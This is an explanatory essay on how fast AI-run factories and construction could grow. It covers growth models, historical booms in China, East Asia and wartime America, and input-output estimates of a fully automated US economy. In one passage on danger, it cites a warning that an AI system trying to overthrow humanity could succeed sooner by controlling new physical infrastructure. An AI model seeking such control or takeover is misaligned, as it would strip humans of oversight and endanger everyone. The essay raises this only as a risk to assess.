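# How fast AI-run factories and construction could grow, and when that growth becomes dangerous

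## What automated growth means and why labour has limited it

An industrial explosion is a proposed period of rapid, compounding growth in physical production, which would start once machines could build more machines without human labour. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar named it in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they describe as rough. Most versions of the idea begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. The argument is that AGI could also operate robots, which could dig ore, pour concrete and assemble more robots. The world economy has doubled every 20 to 30 years since 1900, according to Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021). Several estimates suggest that a fully automated economy would double every one or two years.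 Nobody has built such an economy, so these estimates are calculations that depend on their assumptions.

### Why more factories would not be enough

A rich country has the steel, engineers and savings to build more factories and grow faster, but it lacks the workers to staff them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) points out that companies can manufacture machines and tools but not workers, so an extra factory would stand empty and nobody would use the extra machines it was meant to produce. Binder argues that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out equipment and so doesn't add to the capital stock, the total of machines, buildings and infrastructure used in production.

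Davidson illustrates the same point with laptops. If someone built a billion excellent laptops and gave them to the workers who would gain most from them, output would rise. A second billion would still help somewhat. After ten billion, another billion would make hardly any difference, because each laptop needs a person to use it and there would be no more people to use them.

Economists describe this by how easily producers can swap one input for another. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, note that labour and capital today are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other is plentiful, and the scarcer one limits output. Because capital accumulates as output grows and labour does not, sustained growth has needed techniques that make each worker more productive. The developed world has improved these techniques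 at roughly 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

The economist Robin Hanson writes in a blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, that factories can usually double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but the workforce grows far more slowly, so growth has to come mainly from innovation. He gives no data for that doubling time in the post, and Binder's work with US industrial accounts implies something nearer a year. The argument holds either way, because both times are far shorter than the time it takes to raise and train a worker.

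Robots and AI would change this by turning labour into one more thing that factories make. A small formula shows how much depends on that. Let *A* be the output that one unit of capital yields in a year (Trammell and Korinek gloss it as how many machines a machine can build), *s* the share of output that people reinvest, and *d* the share of capital that wears out each year. The capital stock then grows at the rate

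*g* = *sA* − *d*

With a fixed workforce, *A* falls as the same people get more machines, until *sA* equals *d* and investment only replaces what breaks. Better technology keeps pushing *A* back up, which is how rich countries grow now. If machines supply the labour, *A* no longer falls as their number rises, and the economy can keep growing without new inventions. If, for illustration, *A* is 0.8 and *d* is 0.1, an economy that reinvests everything grows at 0.7 a year and doubles in about twelve months. One that reinvests half grows at 0.3 a year and doubles in a little over two years. If *A* itself rises because robots get better at making robots, growth accelerates. Trammell and Korinek imagine robots that double their numbers in the first year and triple them in the second.

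Trammell and Korinek show that capital can replicate itself quickly as long as machines substitute for people in making *capital goods*, even if consumer goods and services still need human labour. Binder concludes that machines would have to take over construction, machining and assembly, but that whether AI can replace doctors, lawyers or babysitters doesn't affect how fast the machine economy can grow. It does affect how much ordinary people would gain from that growth. In one case that Trammell and Korinek work through, consumption that still depends on human labour grows at only a fraction of the rate of capital.

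### Growth rates and doubling times

Writers on this subject quote growth in two different ways, and at high speeds the difference matters. An annual rate *r* compares one year's output with the previous year's. A continuous rate *g* treats growth as compounding at every instant. To convert one into the other, use *g* = ln(1 + *r*). The doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, is

doubling time = ln 2 / *g* ≈ 0.693 / *g*

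| Annual growth | Continuous rate (per year) | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.030 | 23 years | 1.3 |
| 7% | 0.068 | 10 years | 2.0 |
| 15% | 0.140 | 5 years | 4.0 |
| 80% | 0.588 | 1.2 years | about 360 |

The continuous and annual rates are nearly equal at 3% but far apart at the bottom of the table. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the technical series behind his essay, gives a continuous growth rate of 0.59 a year for a fully automated US economy that reinvests all its output. This is equivalent to annual growth of about 80%, or a doubling every 14 months. Misreading it as 59% annual growth would give a doubling time of 18 months. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) sets the threshold for "explosive" growth at 30% annually, which means a doubling every 2.6 years.

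### Physical output and GDP

Davidson's threshold refers to gross world product, the value of all the goods and services that people buy in a year. It rises when people make more things or better things, and it combines goods and services as different as steel and haircuts by weighting each by its price. Binder measures physical output, such as steel, kilowatt-hours and robots, because, he argues, an industrial explosion would upend the prices that any conversion to GDP relies on, making manufactured goods exponentially cheaper and services that only people can perform relatively expensive.

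An invented example shows how unreliable the dollar measure can be. An economy spends 20 on machines and 80 on services performed by people. Automation then increases the production of machines a hundredfold and cuts their price to a hundredth of what it was, while the services stay the same. Total output has grown 21-fold at the old prices, but only by a quarter at the new ones. An index that keeps updating its prices, which is closer to what statistical offices do, shows about 2.5-fold growth for the same change.

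So an industrial explosion could happen without GDP "exploding", and a forecast of modest GDP growth does not by itself contradict a forecast of fast physical growth. Binder argues that military power, human employment and material abundance all depend on how much gets built, whatever its price. Physical output also seems the right measure for judging danger, since a hundredfold increase in drones is no less of a threat if each drone has become cheap.

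Physical output is also hard to total, because tonnes and kilowatt-hours can't be added together. Binder uses government tables that group millions of products into about 400 sectors and record them in dollars. He warns that the sector shares in his results would shift substantially as relative prices changed. If every sector grew at the same rate, overall growth would be the same however the sectors were weighted. But during the changeover to automated production, robots would start from almost nothing and electricity from a very large base, so a single growth figure would hide very different sector growth rates.

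### Where the idea comes from

John von Neumann worked out the mathematics in a paper he first read at Princeton in 1932. The English version, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), describes an economy that makes goods out of one another, has constant returns to scale (twice the inputs give twice the output), and puts everything beyond the necessities of life back into production. Von Neumann also assumes that natural factors, including labour, can expand "in unlimited quantities". Under these conditions, the fastest rate at which the whole economy can grow depends only on the available techniques. Economists now call this maximum the Von Neumann growth rate. He idealised labour in this way to isolate how goods produce goods, but full automation would make the assumption roughly true.

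Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper that later writers date to 2001, put machine workers into a standard growth model. With cautious parameters, world output grows at 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years as long as people do the work. Once machines can substitute for them, growth jumps to a continuous 45% a year, a doubling every 18 months. Most of that jump comes from Hanson's assumption that the price of computers halves every two years, which makes labour cheaper when machines are the workforce. Without this price decline, lasting growth after the transition drops back to about 4.3% in his equation, because he assumes diminishing returns even when all inputs grow together. In his example, doubling the number of machines and workers raises output by only about 70%. Binder holds technology fixed and assumes constant returns, so in his model replication alone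 keeps growth going.

The two men reach similar doubling times by quite different methods, but their agreement is weaker corroboration than it looks. Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate is not independent either, since they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the method.

Davidson's 2021 report extended the question to the whole world economy and added a second loop, in which AI systems produce ideas that make more AI systems possible. He estimated at least a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100, with a central estimate of around 25% that he called unstable. He also saw at least a 25% chance that growth would slow until the economy doubled only every 50 years or so. These estimates account for his doubts, as of 2021, about whether human-level AI would arrive this century. Davidson and Hadshar examined robots and factories in 2025, and Binder added the industrial accounts in 2026.

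Most economists expect far less from AI, a few percentage points of extra growth at best. Binder replies that such forecasts amount to predicting that full automation will not happen, which he calls a claim about technology, not economics. That seems correct, but whether full automation will happen remains unsettled. The person who cross-posted Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), to a discussion forum fairly cautioned that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is.

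### Three stages

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. The first is AI-directed human labour. People still do the physical work, but AI systems watch through phones or other sensors, advise each worker in real time, improve the running of whole factories and coordinate large projects. The second is fully autonomous robot factories, where robots and other machines replace human physical labour. The third is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures at the atomic scale. Davidson and Will MacAskill later relabelled the last two "autonomous replicators" and "atomically precise manufacturing" in a podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

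The second of these stages is the one that removes the limit on labour. AI direction of human workers could raise output a good deal (Davidson and Hadshar guess about tenfold), but the workforce stays the same size, so the gain comes only once. Growth compounds only when machines can make the machines that do the work. Davidson and Hadshar have in mind machines spread over many factories, each making parts for others, that can together reproduce the whole set, rather than a single robot that builds a copy of itself. They expect the shift between stages to be gradual, with humans doing a shrinking share of the physical work and keeping the tasks at which they have the greatest advantage.

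They expect all this to start later than the corresponding feedback loop in AI research, where AI systems help to build better AI systems. Cognitive work, especially AI research, covers a narrower range of tasks than physical work. It also produces many documents and recordings to train on, whereas data about physical tasks is expensive to gather. And it takes place entirely on computers, so it avoids the practical difficulties of working in the physical world. Binder is less inclined to expect a gap. He thinks an AI that could do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, would already have the skills to control a robot, so the only remaining delay would be manufacturing the robots.

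Davidson and Hadshar also expect physical growth to run more slowly once under way. One of their arguments compares rates of improvement. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every two years, the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or faster, and the efficiency of robot technology doubles perhaps every one to four years. This evidence is thin because the range for robots is a guess and includes the figure for chips, so the contrast depends mostly on algorithms. Their argument about delays is stronger. A developer that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies at once, while the maker of a perfect humanoid robot would need years to produce the first million. Building a complex factory from scratch also takes longer than training an AI system from scratch.

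The first question about automated industry is how fast it could grow, given what is known about factories, robots, chips, energy and minerals. Much of the answer depends on how long those delays are. The second question is when that growth becomes dangerous. Davidson and Hadshar warn that a country with a lead in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive economic and military advantage, and that an AI system trying to overthrow humanity could do so sooner if it controlled new physical infrastructure. Binder calculates that if output doubles every year, a state with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival. Growth might become dangerous at a certain speed, when output doubles faster than governments can respond. The danger might also depend on how little human labour the machines need, even if they multiply slowly.

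## The fastest growth on record, from China to wartime America

China's economy grew 15.2% in 1984 and 14.2% in both 1992 and 2007, according to growth rates calculated from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Gross Domestic Product at Constant Prices*. An economy doubles in 4.9 years at 15.2% a year and in 5.2 years at 14.2%. Countries rarely sustain their best year's growth, so a ten-year average is a fairer benchmark. China's best decade since its market reforms began in 1978 was 2002–2011, when output rose 2.8-fold and growth averaged 10.7% a year in the OECD series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes in FRED's *National Accounts* (2026). Binder's fully automated economy, which doubles every 14 months, would double about four times as fast as an economy growing at China's 1984 rate.

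| Economy and period | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1984 | 15.2% | 4.9 years |
| China, 2007 | 14.2% | 5.2 years |
| China, 2002–11 average | 10.7% | 6.8 years |
| Japan, 1960s average | about 10% | about 7 years |
| South Korea, best ten years | about 11% | about 6.6 years |
| United States, 1940–44 average | about 15% | about 5 years |
| United States, 1942 | about 19% | about 4 years |
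| Shenzhen, four decades from 1979 | a little over 20% | about 3.5 years |

China grew faster in some earlier years, but most of that growth was recovery from a collapse in output. Statistics Times' *GDP Growth of China* (2026), which relays World Bank data, lists growth of 18.2% in 1964 and 17.0% in 1965. Output had fallen by 27.3% in 1961, during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, and by another 5.6% in 1962. Compounding the yearly rates shows that output did not pass its 1960 level until 1965.

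The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Principal Aggregate Indicators on National Economic and Social Development and Growth Rates* gives growth in 2007 as 11.9%. The bureau later raised this to 14.2%, which shortens the doubling time by about a year. Some economists, including Alwyn Young, have argued that official figures understated inflation in the first two decades of reform and so overstated growth. Errors of this size matter when ranking China against South Korea, but they are small compared with the gap between either country's growth rate and a doubling every year or two.

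### What drove China's growth and what ended it

The largest single cause was probably the movement of people out of farming. In 1978 agriculture employed 70.5% of China's workers and produced 27.6% of its GDP, according to the official tables in Xinhua's *China Yearbook 2025* (2026). Industry and construction employed 17.3% and produced 47.6%. The average industrial worker therefore produced about seven times as much value as the average farm worker. One more person moving to a factory would have added less than that, because these figures are averages at prices the state largely set. Still, the moves raised output even without new inventions. Farming's share of workers had fallen to half by 2000 and to 22.2% by 2024.

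The peak of 1984 owed a lot to new rules that let households farm their own plots and keep what they grew beyond a quota. Farm output rose 12.9% that year, while investment was only 34.2% of GDP, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Gross Domestic Product by Expenditure Approach*. The boom of the 2000s relied much more on investment, which exceeded 40% of GDP every year from 2003 and reached 48.3% in 2011, according to a later edition of the same table. State banks lent cheaply to industry, and local governments supplied land, roads and power. China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001, and its exports, measured in dollars, grew 25.4% a year from 2001 to 2007. Foreign companies brought in machinery and methods that Chinese firms could buy or copy.

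China has kept investing heavily, but each unit of investment now produces much less growth. Dividing the growth rate by the share of GDP invested gives 0.44 percentage points of growth per point of investment in 1984, 0.34 in 2007, 0.20 in 2011 and 0.12 in 2024, when China invested 40.6% of its GDP and grew 5.0%. In the formula *g* = *sA* − *d*, *s* stayed high while *A* fell. The ratio is rough, since it credits investment with growth that came from better methods or from farmers changing jobs. But those sources of growth were shrinking too. The farm workforce fell from 360 million in 2000 to 163 million in 2024, and the share of people aged 65 or over rose from 7.0% to 15.6%. As Chinese factories approached the best foreign practice, they had less to copy. The global financial crisis weakened export demand after 2007, and developers eventually built more housing than they could sell. Completed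 floor space fell 27.7% in 2024.

### Japan, South Korea and Shenzhen

Japan grew at about 10% a year through the 1960s, and at 12 or 13% in its best years. Its farms employed around 40% of workers in the mid-1950s and less than 20% by 1970. Japanese companies licensed foreign technology, households saved heavily, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry steered credit and scarce foreign currency towards favoured industries. The oil shock of 1973 ended the boom abruptly, but growth would probably have slowed anyway, because Japan had used up much of its spare farm labour and caught up with foreign methods in many industries.

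South Korea started later and grew slightly faster. By the Bank of Korea's figures, the economy grew by nearly 15% in 1973 and by about 11% a year in its best ten-year stretches, which matches or slightly beats China's best decade. Park Chung-hee's government set export targets, gave exporters cheap loans, and from 1973 pushed companies into steel, shipbuilding and chemicals. Growth slowed in the 1990s for much the same reasons as in Japan, and the economy shrank by about 5% in the Asian financial crisis of 1998.

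Cities can grow faster than countries because workers can move in from outside. Guangzhou, already a large city, grew 18.3% in 1985 and 17.8% in 1988, according to the Guangzhou Municipal Statistics Bureau's *Indices of Gross Domestic Product in Main Years*. Shenzhen, in the same province, is the extreme case. In 1980 China made it a special economic zone, with low taxes and few restrictions on foreign investors, and it was close to Hong Kong's capital and shipping. Officially, its economy grew a little over 20% a year for four decades, and more than 50% a year at the start, when it was tiny. Its population grew roughly 10% a year, from about 300,000 to 17.6 million at the 2020 census. So about half of Shenzhen's economic growth, measured as a continuous rate, matches its population growth. The other half, about 10% a year per resident, is close to what Japan and South Korea achieved as whole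 countries.

Shenzhen comes closer than any country to showing what happens when labour stops being scarce, because the city's employers had almost no shortage of workers. But the city relied on the rest of China for food, steel and electricity, and on the rest of the world for customers. An automated economy as large as a country would have to make most of its own inputs.

### The United States at war

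The US economy grew faster in each year from 1941 to 1943 than China's did in any year of its reform era. US real GDP rose by about 18% in 1941, 19% in 1942 and 17% in 1943, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and by about 77% from 1940 to 1944.

Much of this growth came from putting idle people and factories to work. Unemployment fell from about one American worker in seven in 1940, by an official count that included people on government work schemes, to 1.2% in 1944. The number of people in civilian jobs or the armed forces rose by 36%, from about 48 million to 65 million. Output per person in this group therefore rose by about 30%, partly because people worked longer weeks. The federal government paid for most of the new war plants, decided who got steel, copper and aluminium, and stopped civilian car production in early 1942.

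Growth had already slowed to about 8% in 1944. Few spare workers remained, and the military had most of the equipment it wanted. Output then fell by about 12% in 1946, after the government cancelled its orders. The wartime figures are harder to interpret than peacetime ones. In *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that real GDP for these years means little, because it includes weapons at prices no market had set and because price controls hid inflation in consumer goods. His objection applies less to physical production, since the ships and aircraft were actually built.

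Munitions output grew far faster than the total. Raymond Goldsmith, an economist who had worked at the War Production Board, estimated in 1946 that American production of combat munitions rose from $1.5 billion in 1940 to $42 billion in 1944, at constant prices. That is a 28-fold increase, or a doubling every ten months on average. Production more than quadrupled in 1942 but grew only about 10% in 1944.

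### Why single industries grow faster than whole economies

Wartime munitions output doubled about as fast as Binder's automated economy would, but arms makers could take over car plants and use steel and workers that civilian industries had given up. Military spending rose from about 2% of GDP to about 40%. A country can make that shift only once, and an economy as a whole can turn only to imports and idle capacity for extra resources.

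An economy's growth rate is the average of its industries' growth rates, weighted by their size. The same arithmetic applies to China's power capacity. In 2025 solar capacity grew 35.4% and wind capacity 22.9%, according to pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026) reported that thermal capacity, which is mostly coal, grew only 6%. Total capacity grew 16.1%. Solar contributed about nine of those sixteen points because it was roughly a quarter of the total at the start of the year. An industry that makes up 1% of an economy adds only half a point to overall growth even if it expands by 50%.

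Small industries also have more room to expand before they run out of inputs or buyers. China made 240,000 air conditioners in 1990 and 80 million in 2007, an increase of 40.7% a year, or a doubling every two years. If that growth had continued for another 17 years, China would have been making about 27 billion a year, more than three for every person on Earth.

Heavy industries are a better comparison for automated industry because they can't start from almost nothing and they depend on mines, railways and power stations. The table combines official figures from the National Bureau of Statistics of China for 2007 and from Xinhua for the other years.

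| Chinese output | 1978 | 2000 | 2007 | 2024 | Growth per year, 2001–07 | Doubling time, 2001–07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (billion kWh) | 257 | 1,356 | 3,282 | 10,087 | 13.5% | 5.5 years |
| Crude steel (million tonnes) | 32 | 129 | 489 | 1,005 | 21.0% | 3.6 years |
| Cement (million tonnes) | 65 | 597 | 1,361 | 1,825 | 12.5% | 5.9 years |

GDP grew about 10.9% a year over the same seven years, on the revised figures. Electricity and cement output grew slightly faster than GDP, and steel about twice as fast. But from 1979 to 2024 GDP grew fastest, averaging 8.9% a year, compared with 8.3% for electricity, 7.8% for steel and 7.5% for cement. So China's physical output grew faster than its GDP only while the country was building most rapidly. Steel and cement output both fell in 2024, cement by nearly 10%.

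Steel is perhaps the most telling of these cases, because China was already a major producer in 2000 and still doubled its output every 3.6 years for seven years, using human labor. It managed this partly by importing iron ore from Australia and Brazil. If every country tried to double steel output at once, the world would also have to open new mines.

### Which of these limits automation would remove

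Nearly all of these booms ended or slowed because they ran short of farmers, migrants or unemployed people to hire, a limit that full automation would remove.

Automation would also make it worthwhile to invest far more. In 2007, China got 0.34 points of growth for each point of GDP it invested. By a crude calculation, if it had invested its entire output at the same return, its economy would have grown about 34% a year and doubled every 2.4 years. A shortage of workers would have slowed growth long before that, but Binder's calculation leaves out that limit. In proportional terms, then, about half of the gap between China's 2007 growth and Binder's 14-month doubling comes from the assumption that people reinvest everything. Robots wouldn't make that true, because owners and voters would still decide how much to consume. Even China's government, which was unusually willing to favour investment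 over consumption, never got investment above half of GDP.

Running out of existing technology to adopt is a less serious problem for automated industry than it was for Japan or China, because an economy whose machines supply the labour can keep growing without new inventions.

Growth would still depend on demand for the output, which fell for American arms makers in 1945. New plants also take time to build, and they need ore, energy, land and permission. In *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments on both sides, Epoch AI doubts that resources would limit growth early, because energy use could expand about a thousandfold and urban land about a hundredfold. Those figures are a reasonable answer to the claim that the world is nearly full, but they concern how big the economy could get and are little guide to how quickly anyone could build the mines and power lines. Epoch AI takes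 regulation more seriously, listing it among the strongest arguments against expecting growth of 30% a year or more. It puts the odds of such growth this century at slightly better than even.

China's boom also gives sceptics a good argument. In the 2000s the country had hundreds of millions of farm workers to draw on, cheap credit and officials eager to build, yet even at its peak growth rate it needed about five years to double its output. If planning and construction delays set that pace, replacing workers with robots would speed up growth less than the models predict. But labour may have been scarcer than it looked. Total employment grew only about 1% a year between 2001 and 2007, and people leaving farms had to move, learn new work and find housing. We can't tell from the national figures how much each explanation matters. Steel output doubled in well under five years once there were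 buyers, which I take as some evidence that construction delays alone did not set the national rate.

### China's electricity and solar power in 2025 and 2026

China used 10.4 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 5% more than in 2024 and more than twice as much as the United States, according to Xinhua's *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025* (2026). At that rate, consumption would double in about 14 years. Solar capacity grew seven times as fast that year, as developers added a record 315 gigawatts and brought the total to 1.2 terawatts.

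The stock of panels grew by 35% in 2025, much faster than annual installations. IEA PVPS, the International Energy Agency's solar research programme, counts 317 gigawatts of installations in 2025, only 14% more than in 2024. If developers had added 315 gigawatts again in 2026, the stock would have grown by 26%, because it was now larger.

China added 110.8 gigawatts of solar capacity in the first nine months of 2026, down 53.9% from the same months of 2025, after changes to its renewable electricity pricing, according to pv magazine's *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). By the end of October, solar capacity was 1.33 terawatts, up 16.3% from a year earlier, and total power capacity was 4.16 terawatts, up 10.9%, according to WAM's *China’s installed power capacity reaches 4.16 billion kilowatts* (2026). The new pricing rules made solar farms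 less attractive to build, and more robots would not have changed that. Chinese factories could have made many more panels, so a shortage of workers does not explain the fall.

Power stations also ran less, averaging 2,406 hours from January to October, 214 fewer than a year earlier, partly because solar panels, which produce nothing at night, make up a growing share of capacity. Electricity use over those ten months rose just 3.7%, to 8.94 trillion kilowatt-hours, the Hong Kong news service etnet reported in *《神州能源》能源局：10月全社會用電量同比增速回升至1.6%* (2026). Internet data services, a category that includes data centres, used 40.8% more than a year before. At that rate their consumption would double about every two years, but they accounted for only 1% of China's electricity use.

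## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

The fastest growth on record happened with people running the machines, so it is a poor guide to how fast a fully automated economy could grow. But governments record what each industry uses up and how much equipment it has. Economists can use those records to calculate how long a set of industries would take to produce a copy of itself.

### An economy with one product

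Imagine an economy that makes a single good, which serves as raw material, machine and building alike. Producing $1 of it uses up $0.50 of it as inputs, such as parts and fuel, and another $0.05 to replace worn-out equipment. That leaves $0.45. Robots draw no wages, and in this example nobody consumes anything, so the whole $0.45 can become new equipment. If producing $1 a year takes $0.75 of equipment, the economy grows at

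*g* = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6 a year

and doubles in about 14 months. The formula *g* = *sA* − *d* gives the same answer, with *s* equal to 1, *A* to 0.67 and *d* to 0.07.

A steady surplus of $0.45 a year would take 20 months to add another $0.75 of equipment. The economy doubles sooner because new equipment starts producing immediately, which increases the surplus.

Growth depends far more on how much equipment a given output requires than on how fast that equipment wears out. Halving the equipment required would double growth from 0.6 to 1.2 a year, while equipment that never wore out would raise it only to 0.67. The number of hours each machine runs per week therefore matters a great deal, because running machines longer reduces how many are needed.

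### Machines and energy

Real industries need different amounts of equipment, and they depend on one another. The smallest example with both features has two industries, one making machines and the other energy. Nothing wears out in this example, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| | To make one machine a year | To make one unit of energy a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Energy used up | 0.1 | 0.1 |
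| Machines held as capital | 1 | 4 |

Nobody can install energy as equipment, so the economy should make just enough of it to keep running. If it makes 90 machines a year, they take 9 units of energy. Producing energy also takes energy, so the economy has to make 10 units. The machine factories use up 18 machines as inputs and the energy plants use up one, which leaves 71 to install. The factories already hold 90 machines as capital and the energy plants hold 40, so

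*g* = 71 / 130 ≈ 0.55 a year

and the economy doubles in about 15 months. The energy plants tie up 31% of the capital, although they make only one unit of energy for every nine machines. If a unit of energy needed eight machines as capital instead of four, growth would drop to 0.42, with no change at all in how factories make machines.

The growth rate also depends on the mix of industries. If the economy had twice as many energy plants, half of them would be nearly useless, and it would have 70 machines to add to a capital stock of 170, for a growth rate of 0.41. With half the original number of energy plants, there would be energy for only 45 machines a year, so half the machine factories would be idle and the growth rate would be 0.32. Growth is fastest with nine machines to one unit of energy.

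### Why there is one fastest rate

Economists write the same bookkeeping for any number of industries as

**x** = *A***x** + *D***x** + *gK***x**

Here **x** lists the yearly output of every industry. *A* is now a table instead of the single number in the earlier formula, and each column lists what one industry uses up to make one unit. *D* lists what the industry needs each year to replace worn-out equipment, and *K* lists the equipment it holds. Everything the economy makes therefore goes into current production, replacement or expansion.

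The unknowns are *g* and the proportions of **x**. Rearranging the equation gives

(*I* − *A* − *D*)⁻¹*K***x** = (1/*g*)**x**

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves **x** unchanged. The matrix on the left adds up everything the economy must make to equip its industries: the machine, the steel in the machine, the electricity that went into the steel, and so on back along the supply chain. Multiplying a list of outputs by this matrix usually changes its proportions. A list whose proportions stay the same is an eigenvector, and the factor that scales it is its eigenvalue. In the machine and energy economy the factor is 130/71, or 1.83, and *g* is one divided by that.

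A matrix for 400 industries can have hundreds of eigenvectors, but all except one include impossible outputs, such as minus ten tonnes of steel. The Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees this whenever the matrix has no negative entries and every industry depends on every other, directly or indirectly. So only one mix lets every industry grow at the same rate indefinitely. In any other mix, at least one product is too scarce to support that rate, as machines were in the economy with too many energy plants.

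This is the Von Neumann growth rate. An industry can grow faster for a while by taking resources from others, as American arms makers did in 1942, but the whole economy can't do so for long without better techniques. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* also relies on the turnpike theorem, which implies that a planner who wants the largest possible economy many years from now should move to the fastest-growing mix of products and stay there most of the time. Goods and services that only consumers use, such as haircuts, drop out of that mix because no industry needs them.

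### What the US accounts contain

Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to study how industries depend on one another. Binder recounts that Leontief used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners who feared war with the Soviet Union then used the method to study how quickly industry could remobilise.

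The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses the results to build tables. The most detailed version covers 402 industry groups and exists only for years ending in 2 or 7, according to BEA's *Guide to Interactive Industry Input-Output Accounts Tables*. Binder uses the 2017 table and keeps 398 sectors for which product and industry match. Dividing each industry's purchases by its output gives *A*, in which the entry for steel in car-making is the dollars of steel used per dollar of cars produced.

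The capital table *K* takes more guesswork. BEA reports the value of equipment and structures for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder gives each detailed sector the capital-to-output ratio of its broad industry. He then uses BEA's list of some 60 asset types to work out which industries would have to make that capital. For example, truck makers supply the trucks and machinery makers supply the metal-cutting machines. He also adds the public roads, water systems and power companies that private firms depend on, which raises the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

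The accounts imply that *D*, the share of value lost each year, is typically 10–20% for equipment and 2–4% for structures. BEA bases these rates on the age at which firms retire their assets, so the rates don't rise when machines run longer hours. Binder finds that if wear increased in proportion to output, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points lower for plants on wartime schedules and about nine points lower for plants that never stopped.

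Most American factories run far less than they could. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About the Quarterly Survey of Plant Capacity Utilization (QPC)* describes how the bureau asks manufacturers how much they produce, how much they could produce at full capacity, and how much they estimate they could produce in a national emergency. Binder calls this last level emergency utilization, which means running around the clock with realistic pauses for maintenance. He reduces *K* accordingly, because the same equipment yields more output, but leaves *A* unchanged, because each tonne of steel still takes the same amount of ore.

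If labour were free and everyone reinvested everything, the US economy would grow at 0.61 a year with plants running their current hours, doubling in just over a year. The rate would be 0.77 if plants used their full capacity within existing shifts, 0.85 with emergency utilization, and 1.38 if every machine ran all 168 hours of the week. Using machines more intensively therefore accounts for much of the speed. The emergency utilization figures are managers' estimates of a situation that few of them have experienced.

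### Adding robots and computing

Binder adds one industry to build the robots that replace workers and another to build the computers, bringing the total to 400 sectors. He prices a humanoid robot body at $30,000 and assumes that one robot, working nearly around the clock, replaces about four full-time workers who cost $70,000 a year each. An industry therefore needs about $0.10 worth of robots for every $1 a year of physical labour it replaces. No company mass-produces such robots yet, so he estimates the inputs needed to make them from a mix of similar industries: 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment.

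The computing industry runs the data centres needed to replace every worker, including manual workers, because the AI that controls a robot runs there too. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Binder adopts Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ calculations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. The server performs about 30 times that many and can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while people work only about 2,000, so one server replaces roughly 130 workers. Replacing $1 a year of labour therefore takes about $0.05 of data centre.

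At these prices, replacing workers slows growth only slightly, from a rate of 0.85 to 0.79 with emergency utilization. A robot that does $260,000 of work a year would pay for a $30,000 body in six weeks. The economy still needs most of a year to double because a robot can do that much work only in a factory, in a mine or on a building site, and these take much longer to reproduce than the robot does.

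Binder also tests costs ten times as high for both robot bodies and computing. Growth with emergency utilization then falls to 0.46, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every ten or eleven. In his later essay, Binder writes that a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly", which seems inconsistent with a fall of about 40%. An AGI might need even more computing than this. Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so its upper end may be a hundred times the figure in the model. An AGI that needed that much computing would slow growth considerably, at least until it became cheaper to run. AI systems so far have quickly become cheaper to run.

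| Growth rate per year | Current hours | Full production | Emergency utilization | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With robots and computing at ten times the cost | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Central costs, plus costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| The same, plus time to build and install | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

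The bottom row gives Binder's headline results. With emergency utilization, the economy grows at 0.59 a year and doubles in 1.2 years. If plants never stop, it grows at 0.95 a year and doubles in nine months. He expects a real automated economy to fall between the two, because robots could change tools and make repairs faster than people do, but furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out. These results allow for poorer ores, a costlier power supply, and average waits of six months for structures and one month for equipment. They do not include the tenfold costs. Roughly combining those costs with the other adjustments gives a doubling time of about two years with emergency utilization.

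### What such an economy would make

An economy growing at its maximum rate would have a very different mix of sectors from today's United States. The table shows estimates from *The AI Industrial Explosion* of each sector's share of output at central costs.

| Sector | Share of US output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
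| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | 1.4% |
| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

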